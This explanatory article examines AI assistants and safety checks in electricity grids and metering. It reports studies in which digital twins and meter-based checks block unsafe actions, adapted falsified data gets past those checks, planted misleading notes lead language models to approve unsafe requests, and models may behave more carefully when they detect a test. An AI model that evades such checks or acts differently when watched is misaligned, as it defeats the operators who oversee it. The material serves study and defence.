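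A check can detect a faulty result without blocking it. In one published example, GridMind calculated the cheapest way to run a test network with 4,242 megawatts of demand, but the reported generation was only 3,868 megawatts. The check detected the gap of about 374 megawatts, nearly 9% of demand. The assistant still reported the cost, rated the solution's convergence as good and mentioned the gap further down. In a second example, it warned of the same gap, then analysed 186 possible equipment failures and recommended improvements to the network.

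The assistant disclosed the problem and suggested likely causes, including a simple reporting mismatch. If that was the cause, a strict block would have withheld a usable answer. But an operator in a hurry might read the cost and miss the warning. A control room could reasonably show the error first and withhold the cost until an engineer has explained the gap.

GridMind's tests also show that tools don't make every model reach the same conclusion. Five of six models named the same five critical lines and put the worst overload at 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, named a slightly different set and reported 165%. Each model had to decide which failures to examine and how to rank them, so the answers could differ even though software did the calculations.

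*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) adds a check that the Greek layer lacks. A digital twin calculates each proposed action's effect on the network and blocks the action if it would overload a line, cut off part of the grid or leave too many customers without supply. Rafy tested this on a small standard network with a program that deliberately proposed bad actions. Of 500 proposals, 421 were unsafe. A format check alone let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious text let 210 through, and the twin let none through.

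Rafy points out that the zero is partly a result of the set-up, because the same calculation decided which actions were unsafe and which to block. The result confirms that the software applied its rule correctly. The protection depends on accurate grid data, and *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reports that earlier studies did not test what happens when the data shared by an assistant and its check is corrupted.

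Still, the two designs would work well together. The Greek layer sends the action to a person for approval, and Rafy's twin would show that person what the action would do. For metering, the equivalent might be software that counts the homes on a disconnection list, looks up how many have medical equipment and shows both numbers on the approval screen.

### Is it still more than a search box?

The language model added something even though it was limited to nine tools and five steps and was not allowed to type numbers. Mylonas and colleagues tested this by replacing it with a simple program, close to a search box, that matched words in the question to a tool. They kept the layer the same. The program completed 77.4% of the routine tasks, compared with 92.5% for the language model.

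The objection is stronger than it looks from those figures, though. In each round the program failed 14 of the 62 routine tasks. It misclassified two wind questions as solar, and the other 12 failures were multi-step tasks that all needed the same two tools in the same order. A programmer could probably have added a rule for that sequence, and the program would then have completed 60 of 62 tasks (96.8%), more than the language model did. On the other hand, the tasks were written from templates, which suits a program that looks for fixed words. Real operators misspell things, use local names and refer back to earlier questions. A language model should handle such requests much better, but the test hardly measured this advantage.

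The layer made the assistant more useful than the same model without limits. Success on routine tasks rose from 47.3% to 92.5%, although the scoring required supported figures, which the layer is designed to provide. The step limit had little effect on task completion at the chosen setting. The model completed 19 of 24 multi-step runs when allowed three steps, and 21 when allowed either five or eight.

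Building the tools takes more work. A clerk who asks whether a home used more this week than last needs an answer such as "consumption rose by 13%". Under the Greek rules the model may not calculate that percentage, even from two correct totals, so somebody has to write a tool that compares two periods. The next clerk may want the comparison adjusted for the weather, which needs another tool. The check on figures also rejects some correct answers. It withheld two replies in one set of 132, and one of those gave the right number. The user received the standard summary instead, which was less fluent but still correct.

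A utility can set different limits for different tasks. Staff could use an assistant with fewer limits to draft a letter or explain a procedure, and the strict one for anything that reports a customer's usage or proposes an action. The log of requests that the strict assistant could not answer would show which tools to build next.

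## What if the safety check relies on the same wrong data?

Rafy's digital twin blocked every unsafe action partly because its data matched the test network exactly. In a second experiment, Rafy introduced errors into the data. When the real lines could carry 20% less power than the twin's records showed, the twin accepted 30.09% of the unsafe actions. When the records overstated the limits by only 5%, the twin still accepted 10.24%. With errors of up to 20% in measured demand, the twin accepted fewer unsafe actions (5.63%), probably because some errors were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out.

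Suppose the records give a line's limit as 100 megawatts, but it can safely carry only 80. An assistant proposes an action that would put 90 megawatts on the line. The digital twin checking the action reads the same record, finds 10 megawatts to spare and approves. The operator sees that the two systems agree, but both relied on the same wrong limit. Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas calls this a shared-evidence failure in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, published in November 2026.

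The same problem can occur with meters. If a supplier's database wrongly lists an occupied flat as empty, the assistant may propose disconnecting it. An approval screen that reads the same database will also show the flat as empty, so the clerk reviewing the proposal will have no reason to refuse.

### Common-cause failure

Safety engineers knew about this problem long before language models. Functional safety is the discipline of making control and protection equipment fail rarely and safely. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, covers common-cause failures, in which one event disables two or more separate channels at once. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. If one technician miscalibrates every sensor on a tank, the root cause is the calibration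 error, and the coupling factor is that the same person calibrated them all. For an assistant and its twin, the root cause might be an outdated line limit, and the coupling factor the database they both read.

A second check loses much of its benefit if even a small share of its failures have the same cause as the first check's. Suppose two checks each fail once in 100 uses. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 uses. If 15% of each check's failures have a cause that makes both fail, both fail in about 15 of every 10,000 uses (0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015).

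Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They estimated that 15% of failures in sensors measuring level, pressure, temperature and flow came from a cause that can disable several sensors at once. The industry's handbook had assumed 6%. An assistant and the digital twin that checks it may share nearly all their data, so the percentage for them could be far higher.

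An explosion at a British fuel depot in 2005 shows how alarms can fail when they rely on the same wrong data as the display. According to *Buncefield*, the accident report by the Competent Authority (the regulators), the gauge on a petrol tank stuck at 03:05 on 11 December. The level shown in the control room stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. The tank had three alarms at different levels, but all three used the stuck gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the contractor that installed it had not fitted one. Petrol overflowed from 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people.

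The three alarms protected against a stuck gauge no better than one alarm would have. The switch was independent, but nobody had made sure it worked.

### Adding a meter reading

Xia proposes giving the check a measurement that the assistant's estimate did not use, and applies this to solar power. Solar panels raise the voltage on local lines when they export electricity, so a network operator may limit their export on sunny days. An assistant might then propose lifting the limit for a few owners, which is safe only if nobody's voltage would go too high.

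Engineers often give voltages "per unit", meaning as a multiple of the normal voltage. For an American home, 1.000 per unit is the normal 120 volts. The study's upper limit is 1.050, or 126 volts.

Suppose the software estimates the voltage at the end of a street as 1.032, but the estimate is false. The twin calculates that the extra solar power would add 0.012. The ordinary check adds the two:

1.032 + 0.012 = 1.044

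This is below 1.050, so the check approves. The independent check reads a smart meter on the street instead, and the meter shows 1.043:

1.043 + 0.012 = 1.055

That is 126.6 volts, so the check rejects the request and refers it to a person. The check still uses the twin's predicted rise but no longer relies on the false starting voltage.

In Xia's design, the ordinary check runs first. If it approves, the software reads meters at the four points where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise. The measured voltage plus the predicted rise must be within the limit at all four. When the software instead chose the points with the highest estimated voltage, false estimates could make the worst point look safe, and unsafe approvals under false data rose from 3.2% to 15%.

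As a last step, the system makes a quarter or half of the change, reads the meters again, and compares the actual rise with the predicted one. If they differ too much, it rejects the rest of the change.

### How the two checks compared

Xia tested this by adding 26 solar systems to a standard test case, a simulated local network with 123 connection points. One model represented the true network, and the operator's software had no access to it. A second model, the twin, used records and measurements into which Xia could introduce errors. Xia created 1,654 requests to lift export limits. All were close calls, because the safe ones would leave the highest voltage between 1.040 and 1.0495 and the unsafe ones would take it to between 1.0505 and 1.065.

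With correct data, the ordinary check approved only 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected only 3% of the safe ones. In the main test with falsified data, it approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests. It included standard statistical tests for bad data, but the falsified data passed them. The independent check approved 3.1% (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 7.3%), and none of the requests it approved would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

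| Check | Unsafe requests approved, falsified data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase record | Safe requests rejected, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary check with a limit 0.5% lower | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary check with a limit 1% lower | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| New readings from the falsified source | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Four smart-meter readings | 3% | 28% | 21% |
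| Four smart-meter readings and a partial trial | 3% | 12% | 22% |

A stricter limit was a poor substitute for better evidence. Lowering the limit by 1% blocked every safe request in the test and still let through 22% of the unsafe ones. Taking new readings from the falsified source didn't help much either, because they could be false in the same way.

The independent check rejected 22% of the safe requests. Each time, a solar owner would lose some income or a person would have to review the request. Most of the rejected requests were very close to the limit, where a small meter error can change the result. A check based on the meter readings alone rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. Most everyday requests are further from the limit, so a utility should see a lower rejection rate.

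Operators already combine many measurements into one estimate of the network's state, and they could add the four meter readings to it. Xia compared this with having the software check the readings directly, with both methods tuned to reject about 10% of safe requests. The combined estimate approved 31.9% of the unsafe requests, compared with 8.4% for the direct check. Because the estimate also included many false readings, the true ones moved it only about a sixth of the way back. Giving the falsified source much less weight reduced the approvals to 10.4%, which was not significantly different from the direct check, but the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust.

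### Wrong records

A network's records can be wrong even if nobody has attacked it. Local power lines usually have three live wires, called phases, and most homes connect to just one. A crew repairing storm damage may connect a home to a different phase and forget to update the database.

Suppose the records put a solar system on phase A when it is really on phase B. The twin predicts a voltage rise of 0.012 on phase A, where the meters read 1.030, and gets a safe total of 1.042. The power actually raises phase B from 1.043 to 1.055. The meters are accurate, but the software used the ones on the wrong phase. The records may also list a meter under the wrong phase.

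The ordinary check approved 42% of the 98 unsafe requests in this test. Adding the meter readings reduced that to 28%, and adding the partial trial as well reduced it to 12%. The trial helps because the voltage on phase A doesn't rise as predicted. But when the trial makes only a quarter of the change, the missing rise in the example is 0.003, about twice the random error of roughly 0.0014 in comparing two readings. Most of the unsafe requests that were still approved had a trial this small. A larger trial would show the error more clearly but might itself push the voltage over the limit.

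The bad-data tests caught larger mistakes, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position. In that case, no check that included these tests approved an unsafe request. However, the ordinary check also rejected every safe request, and would keep doing so until somebody corrected the record.

### Attacks adapted to the new check

The falsified data in the main test targeted the ordinary check. Xia then tested the independent check on 143 new unsafe requests, assuming the attacker knew how it worked. The first version of the check approved 87% of them because its predicted rise still depended partly on falsified data. Xia changed the calculation to start from the export limits the operator had set, and the approval rate fell to 20%. Attacks not adapted to the check succeeded in 11% of the same cases.

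Adapted attacks got 78% of unsafe requests past the version that added the meter readings to the estimate, so the direct check still did much better. It also approved only 1.7% of the worst requests, those that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. But it approved one unsafe request in five overall, which is a lot for a safety check, and an attacker who tried other approaches might do better than Xia's attacker did.

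### Would a language model check for itself?

None of these results depends on who makes the request. Xia also tested language models as the requester, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The models could use the estimate and the twin, read meters and run partial trials. The study had 150 cases, 50 each with correct data, falsified data and wrong phase records. Running them with different instructions and attacks gave 1,500 runs in total.

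The models read meters in 89% to 100% of runs without being told to. Under two kinds of falsified data, they faced 174 unsafe requests in total and caused no violations, whereas a simple program that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request. Xia had expected the models to repeat the ordinary check's mistakes when nothing forced them to verify.

The models checked less reliably when the data included a misleading note. With the note, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, but none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Wrong phase records led to violations in four of 23 unsafe cases for Haiku, one for Sonnet and none for Opus. When Xia wrote the checking procedure into the instructions, Haiku's count fell to one, while Sonnet's rose to four and Opus's to two. Xia tested the changes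 for Haiku and Sonnet and found neither statistically significant.

In total, there were eight violations in 330 unsafe runs without an enforced check. Xia later applied the independent check to the same decisions and found that it would have prevented seven of them. The improvement was statistically significant for the three models together (*p* = 0.016), but there were too few violations to show this for any one model.

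The models were also cautious with safe requests. With correct data, they released 68% to 76% of the solar power they could have released safely. The simple program released 96% with the independent check enforced. It caused a few more violations than the models did under the same check, but a utility may not need a language model for a decision this narrow.

In a further study, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent check as a tool. In half the runs, the models could choose whether to use it. In the other half, the software carried out an approval only if the check had passed exactly that action, much like the approval tokens in the Greek design. Each model had 298 runs under each rule, 164 of them with unsafe requests.

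| Model | Used the check when optional | Violations when optional | Violations when compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |

Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations, and the small increases were not significant (*p* = 0.73 and 0.25). The models were already using the check nearly every time. Almost all the remaining violations were requests that the check had wrongly passed, mostly because of wrong phase records. In one other case, the partial trial itself went 0.01% over the limit.

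A program that never used the check caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory, although it then released no solar power at all. A utility can't be sure that next year's model will be as careful as Haiku and Sonnet, so it makes sense to enforce the check anyway. Enforcing it reduced safe solar power by only 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, and neither loss was significant.

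All three models come from one company. Xia designed both the tools and the cases, and the falsified data was not adapted to how the models checked it.

### When agents pass errors to each other

In a system with several agents, one agent's output becomes the next one's evidence. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) describe software that checks the messages passed between agents. They simulated a rural network of 97 connection points with three agents. The first forecasts demand and renewable generation, the second estimates voltages, and the third decides how much to charge batteries and limit renewable output. The third is a language model with 0.83 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models in ordinary assistants.

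GridAnchor compares each number in a message with the measurements and with a simplified physical model of the network. If the forecast implies a different voltage from the estimate, GridAnchor raises the suspicion scores of both numbers. It replaces the numbers it flags and queries the later agents again. If the proposed action still looks wrong, GridAnchor changes it as little as possible to keep voltages within limits.

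Bahi and Masrur inserted errors such as swapped values, wrong units and old messages. In the worst case, a unit error by the third agent raised the voltage to 1.067 at seven points, though every measurement was correct. With GridAnchor, the highest voltage at that step was 1.043.

GridAnchor scored 0.846 over 52 test days on a detection scale where 1 is perfect. The best of six other detectors scored 0.837, which is not significantly different. One of those six runs several copies of each agent and compares their answers. When Bahi and Masrur gave it the minimum size of error to count, it scored 0.874, which is not significantly different from GridAnchor's score either.

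The agents also ran the simulated network for 16 days, with three sets of inserted errors. Without protection, 0.07% of voltage readings, taken at each point every 15 minutes, were outside the limits. GridAnchor reduced this to zero. Two simpler detectors left only 0.0002% when combined with GridAnchor's method of correcting actions, so the correction may matter more than the detector. GridAnchor cut 8.9% more renewable output than a controller that knew the true state of the network.

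Few errors spread between agents. Only three of the 257 errors inserted into the forecasts and estimates led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the third agent's own messages.

GridAnchor was weakest when a false message was consistent with the other data. It scored only 0.224 on old messages that were internally consistent. It also flagged 26.9% of the forecasting agent's own errors in forecasting demand, because an error at one point hardly affects the network's other measurements. Comparing several forecasting models caught fewer of these errors (19.4%), since the models had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes.

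GridAnchor assumes that the measurements are roughly right and the agents may be wrong. It would therefore probably miss Xia's falsified data, because the agents' messages would agree with the false measurements. A utility with several agents might need both kinds of check.

### How far can a utility rely on its meters?

All of this evidence comes from simulation. Xia tested one network at single moments, so the study doesn't show how the check would perform over a day of changing cloud cover. Reading meters on demand takes minutes, which is acceptable for lifting an export limit but too slow in an emergency.

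The meters also have to be accurate. Xia assumed a typical fixed error of 0.3%. If the meter in the example read 0.3% low, it would show 1.040, and the check would still reject the request, with a total of 1.052. If it read 0.6% low, it would show 1.037, and the check would wrongly approve the request, with a total of 1.049. Reducing the typical fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% cut unsafe approvals from 4.0% to 1.4% and rejections of safe requests from 36% to 9%.

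A safety check that reads more meters catches more unsafe requests, but meter errors are also more likely to make it reject a safe one. With one meter, the check approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2% of unsafe requests and rejected 37% of safe ones.

Blakely, Reno and Ashok, in *AMI Data Quality and Collection Method Considerations*, call fixed errors "a common issue" in installed meters. In their simulation of 1,379 homes, fixed errors of up to 2% did not affect a method for identifying which phase each home is connected to, because the method used only changes in voltage. Xia's partial trial has the same advantage, since a meter that reads 0.3% low does so both before and after.

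Smart meters do at least measure voltage well. In *Challenges in the Proper Metrological Verification of Smart Energy Meters*, Bracale, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) tested three meters from each of three manufacturers in a laboratory and found no deviations in ordinary voltage readings, even with a disturbance added to the supply. The same meters made large errors in measuring flicker and distortion, and one manufacturer's model misreported the frequency by as much as 50 hertz while the true frequency stayed at 50 hertz. A safety check based on flicker, distortion or frequency would need better instruments.

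*Enabling Scalable Topology Inference in Distribution Systems via Constrained Multi-Source Inference* (2026) describes failed meters that report unrealistically low voltages or the same value all the time. It recommends filtering out such readings but warns that removing too many can leave parts of the network unobserved.

Faulty records are harder to deal with, because a utility finds its meters through the same database that the assistant uses. In *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2025) worked with Oncor, a large Texas network company, and put the accuracy of its connection and phase records at around 80%. Some records linked homes to transformers miles away. They raised the accuracy of the connection records to over 95% by combining addresses with voltage readings from 8,331 meters. If other companies' records are similar, wrong phases like those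 in Xia's test are common in normal operation, and a utility should probably correct its records before it relies on a twin to approve anything.

Meter readings could also help prevent a wrong disconnection. If the database lists flat 7 as empty but its meter recorded 0.9 kilowatt-hours between six and half past six yesterday evening, somebody was probably cooking there. Software could look for such use before a clerk sees the request. But if an installer swapped the records of flats 7 and 8, and flat 8 is empty, the database will show flat 8's low reading under flat 7, and the check will wrongly confirm that flat 7 is empty. Knocking on the door, or comparing the serial number on the meter with the one in the database, would reveal the mistake.

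## How much testing would show that it is reliable enough?

Suppose a utility deliberately swaps the meter records of ten pairs of flats, and its checking software catches all ten. Software that misses one swap in ten on average would also pass this test about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

A test without failures does put an upper limit on the failure rate, and the limit depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after such a result, set this chance to 5%:

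(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If software completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Software with a failure rate above this limit would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The rule is rough for small samples. For ten trials it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

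If the assistant fails once during the test, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials. If it fails twice, it takes about 6,300. If developers fix the fault, the earlier trials no longer count, because they tested a different program. A strict test can also reject a good assistant. One that fails once in 10,000 questions has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

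### How many trials did the Greek study run?

The governance layer that Mylonas and colleagues built enforced its four rules in all 1,416 runs of their four-model test. If every run counts as an independent trial, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.2%. At that limit, a utility whose staff ask 500 questions a day would see about one broken rule a day.

But the 1,416 runs came from 118 tasks, each run three times on each of four models. A task that goes well once will probably go well again, especially with the models' randomness set to zero. Many tasks also shared the same wording.

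| What counts as one trial | Trials | Upper limit | Failures a day at that limit, with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run | 1,416 | 0.2% | 1 |
| Each task | 118 | 2.5% | 12 or 13 |
| Each distinct wording | 87 | 3.4% | 17 |

The truth probably lies between the first two rows. A standard formula for grouped data estimates the effective number of trials as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of runs per task, here 12, and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task. If *r* is 0.5, the 1,416 runs are worth about 218 independent ones, and the limit is 1.4%. Nobody can measure *r* from a test without failures, so 0.5 is only a guess. Mylonas and colleagues themselves warn that their limits describe this set of tasks and not live operation.

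Only 15 of the tasks needed an operator's approval, so counting by task gives an upper limit of 18% for the rate of actions taken without approval. That is far too pessimistic as an estimate, because the approval step is ordinary code that a programmer can read and check. Nobody can check a model's choice of data this way, so the utility has to rely on test results for that part. In the main test, 18 of 315 answers (5.7%) did not give the facts the question asked for. At that rate, 500 similar questions a day would produce about 29 unsatisfactory answers.

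### Safety integrity levels

Safety engineers use IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, which ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. At Buncefield, for example, a switch should have stopped the flow of petrol. The table gives the levels for low-demand functions, which are needed no more than once a year.

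| Level | Average chance of failing when needed | Clean trials to show a rate below the upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three only to give a sense of scale. A manufacturer can't earn SIL 2 with 300 clean trials. The ranges mainly describe random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and it can fail every time the same conditions return. The standard therefore also requires a precise specification and controlled methods of design, coding and review. A language model has no specification of what it will answer to each question, and reviewers can't check its billions of numerical weights as they would check lines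 of code.

An assistant that answers 500 questions a day is also used too often to count as a low-demand system. For functions in frequent use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. One failure a day is more than 4,000 times that limit. Most of an assistant's failures would not be dangerous, but even if only one in a hundred were, the rate would be about 40 times the limit.

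A utility should therefore not count an assistant as a safety function. Suppose a line needs a protection relay that fails no more than once in 1,000 overloads. Engineers might accept one that fails once in 100 because they expect the assistant to warn staff of nine overloads in ten. If the assistant then misses an overload, perhaps because its data are stale, the line has only the weaker relay. Engineers could, however, build some of the software around the model to the standard, such as a fixed cap on disconnections, because they can specify exactly what it must do.

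### Knowing about grids

Power-sector benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, measure several abilities, and the best-known one tests knowledge. EPRI had 94 specialists write and review questions across 35 areas of power engineering. According to EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025), the leading models answered 83 to 86% of multiple-choice questions correctly. When they had to write the answers themselves, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points, and the top models got 46 to 71% of the expert-level questions right.

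A test's format can hide differences between models. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides from November, reports that four models each scored 88% on multiple-choice questions when they could search the web. On open questions, GPT-5 scored 67% and Grok 4 scored 52%.

Scores also vary by topic. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025), presented for EPRI, reports preliminary results from autumn 2025. The average score across models was 90% for resource adequacy (whether a grid will have enough generation), 77% for outage coordination, and 52% for the hard questions about outage coordination. CAISO's agents help with outage coordination, but they can look up procedures and past outages, while the test measured how well models answer without looking anything up.

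All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find the right meter, because none of the questions required it to query a utility's database.

### Handling data

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) came closer to that. It tested nine models on 300 questions about records generated for 761 items of grid equipment. The records included two years of hourly readings and nearly 25,000 reports. Each model had up to 50 tool calls and five minutes per question, and an answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

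OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did best, averaging 74.2% over three kinds of question. It correctly answered 85.0% of questions about how one device changed after an inspection and 88.9% of those about whether a recorded fault still met a revised rule. It got only 48.7% right when it had to compare several devices, as it would if a manager asked which of five transformers had drifted furthest from normal. Finding the data was only part of the difficulty, since Kimi-K3 retrieved about two-thirds of the data it needed for these comparisons but got only 2.7% of the answers right.

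The evidence on real meter readings is more limited. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data*, Martín-Abellán and Kröll (2026) tested an assistant called OpenMeter on about 7.5 million rows from 132 meters, with outages and counter resets left in. They wrote 62 questions with known answers, used 13 to refine the instructions and kept 49 for the test. On a small local model, dividing the work among three agents raised accuracy by 6.1 percentage points over the best single agent, a difference of three answers out of 49.

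Even a perfect score on 49 questions would leave an upper limit of about 6% on the error rate. Martín-Abellán and Kröll also checked that each reference query returned some data, so the set probably has no questions where the correct answer is that the readings are missing. Their main score compares database query results, but a clerk reads the sentence the assistant writes from those results.

### Carrying out engineering studies

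Other benchmarks test whether a model can run a grid study. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the 20 most harmful pairs of line failures on a small simulated grid. A model could check 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst 20 on average, and its results varied widely between eight versions of the grid. A simple program that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%, and random choice found 8%. The study's model of the grid left out voltage limits, so these figures are weak evidence of how a control room would fare with such an assistant. They are still a reason to compare an assistant with a simple rule before paying for it.

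*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark also from June 2026, tested six models on a short-circuit study, ten times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 completed the study every time, Claude Haiku 4.5 seven times, and the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B never. A run counted as complete if the model carried out all the stages within the rules, which is easier than ranking the faults correctly. Even with ten successes in ten runs, a model's true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

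The US Department of Energy has built a testbed, rather than a fixed set of questions, for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. Its cybersecurity office, CESER (2026), announced the testbed, called Stormbreaker, in July 2026 with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a task harder until the model fails. The announcement gives no scores, so it is not yet evidence that any assistant is reliable.

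### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. Suppose 10% of clerks' questions are of a kind the test left out, such as questions about customers with two meters, and the assistant gets half of those wrong. Its true failure rate is then at least 5%, even if it answered all 3,000 test questions correctly. Martín-Abellán and Kröll cite an earlier study of a private industrial database in which the best method answered only 41% of questions correctly, although such methods often do well on tidier public tests.

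Data also change after the test. A new tariff adds rows to a table, a new type of meter reports every 15 minutes instead of every 30, or a contractor renames a column. In Britain, a trial from April to September would include neither of the days when the clocks change, so the utility would have to add them from old records.

An assistant can also answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. When Mylonas and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.7 in the Greek study, the model's accuracy in choosing the right tool and inputs fell from 96.8% to 91.9%. A utility should test at the temperature it will use and ask each question several times. It still needs to test new questions, because repeating a question only measures how consistent the assistant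 is.

Testers can inflate a score by retrying failures. An assistant that is right 80% of the time has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) therefore allows a retry only when something outside the agent caused the failure, such as a lost connection. It also keeps the answers where the agent can't read them, and generates new cases from a secret starting number so that models can't have seen them in training.

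A model may also detect that it is being tested, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 says has become more common. A customer called "Test User 7" whose readings are all round numbers would be an obvious clue. If the model answers more carefully when it detects such clues, the test will understate its failure rate in real use, and more trials of the same kind won't correct that. Using realistic records and running a trial on live questions both help.

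### When the supplier changes the model

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and data that was tested. Companies that host models replace them with newer versions and eventually withdraw the old ones. A utility that receives 500 questions a day could collect 3,000 trials in six days, but 30,000 would take 60 days. If the model changed every six weeks, the count would have to restart before it reached 30,000.

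In the Greek study, 5.9% of runs failed their task with Mistral-Nemo, the model used to develop the instructions, and 10.2% failed with gpt-oss 20B. A utility could see a similar rise if its supplier replaced the model its staff had written instructions for. A newer model, though often better overall, can still make mistakes on questions the old model answered correctly.

Test evidence about the governance layer survives a change of model much better than evidence about the answers does.

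After each update, the utility can rerun a saved set of questions and compare the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, it would need about 2,300 questions for each version, if the two samples are independent. With only a few dozen questions, it would detect only a serious decline. The utility could also ask its supplier to keep one version available for an agreed time and to give notice before changing it. An open-weight model on the utility's own computers changes only when the utility decides, but any new instruction or tool description would still need testing.

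### From old questions to limited use

Testing is best done in stages, starting where a mistake does no harm. Each stage can reveal problems that the others miss, so a good result in one doesn't make the next unnecessary.

The utility can begin by giving the assistant several thousand questions that staff have already answered, with names removed, and comparing its answers with theirs. This takes the least work of any way to measure errors in choosing meters, dates and units. Somebody must first check the staff's answers, which would take 150 hours for 3,000 questions at three minutes each. When every assistant tested fails the same question, the test itself may be wrong. Trashchenkov found a fault in the scoring software this way. The comparison can't reveal an error that the staff's answer shares, such as one caused by a wrong multiplier in the database, and it doesn't show what people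 will ask once they have an assistant.

The next tests use seeded faults, which are errors that the testers put into a copy of the data. They might delete four evening readings, duplicate a tariff row or freeze a sensor's value, and then see whether the assistant gives a warning. They should confirm that each fault reached the model, as Mylonas and colleagues did. That team also added a harmless tool that the layer was supposed to refuse, to check that the block worked.

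Testers need far fewer trials if they seed faults, which means deliberately putting them into the test cases. Suppose 5% of questions involve missing readings, and the utility wants the assistant to overlook the gap in no more than 1 in 1,000 of all questions. The utility can then accept a miss in 2% of the cases with gaps (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001), and about 150 trials with seeded gaps and no misses would show that. The calculation depends on the 5% being right. It also covers only this fault, and testers can't seed a fault that nobody has thought of.

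An assistant that proposes or carries out actions should also be tested in simulation. The utility can connect it to simulated meters or a digital twin and give it thousands of requests, including ambiguous ones, such as a request that mentions Mill Court without saying which of the two buildings it means. A wrong command then disconnects no real customers, and the testers can see which meters it would have reached. They can also increase the number of meters or the length of the task until something fails. But the simulated network may lack the delays, faulty records and odd equipment of the real one, and it can't show how a household or a repair crew would respond.

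In silent running, the assistant receives real questions while staff answer them as usual without seeing its answers. At 500 questions a day, 30 days give 15,000 pairs of answers to compare. If the assistant and the staff disagree on 2% of them, the utility has to investigate 300 cases, and the assistant will sometimes be right. Checking only the disagreements would miss errors that both made. Suppose the utility also checks 300 of the 14,700 matching answers at random and finds no error. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the matching answers, or 147, could still be wrong.

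Silent running tests the assistant on real questions and current data, and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. It can't show whether staff will believe a wrong answer, because they don't see the assistant's answers. The questions may also change when staff start asking the assistant directly, since people often type less carefully to a program than to a colleague.

Limited use is the first stage that tests people and the assistant together. A few clerks might use a read-only assistant for one district, with the old screens still open. EPRI Journal recommends starting where errors are easy to detect and have little effect. If ten clerks each ask 20 questions a day, they will ask 12,000 in 60 working days. If a supervisor checks one answer in twenty and finds no errors, only the 600 checked answers count as clean trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 0.5%. Customers'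 complaints may expose some errors in the unchecked answers.

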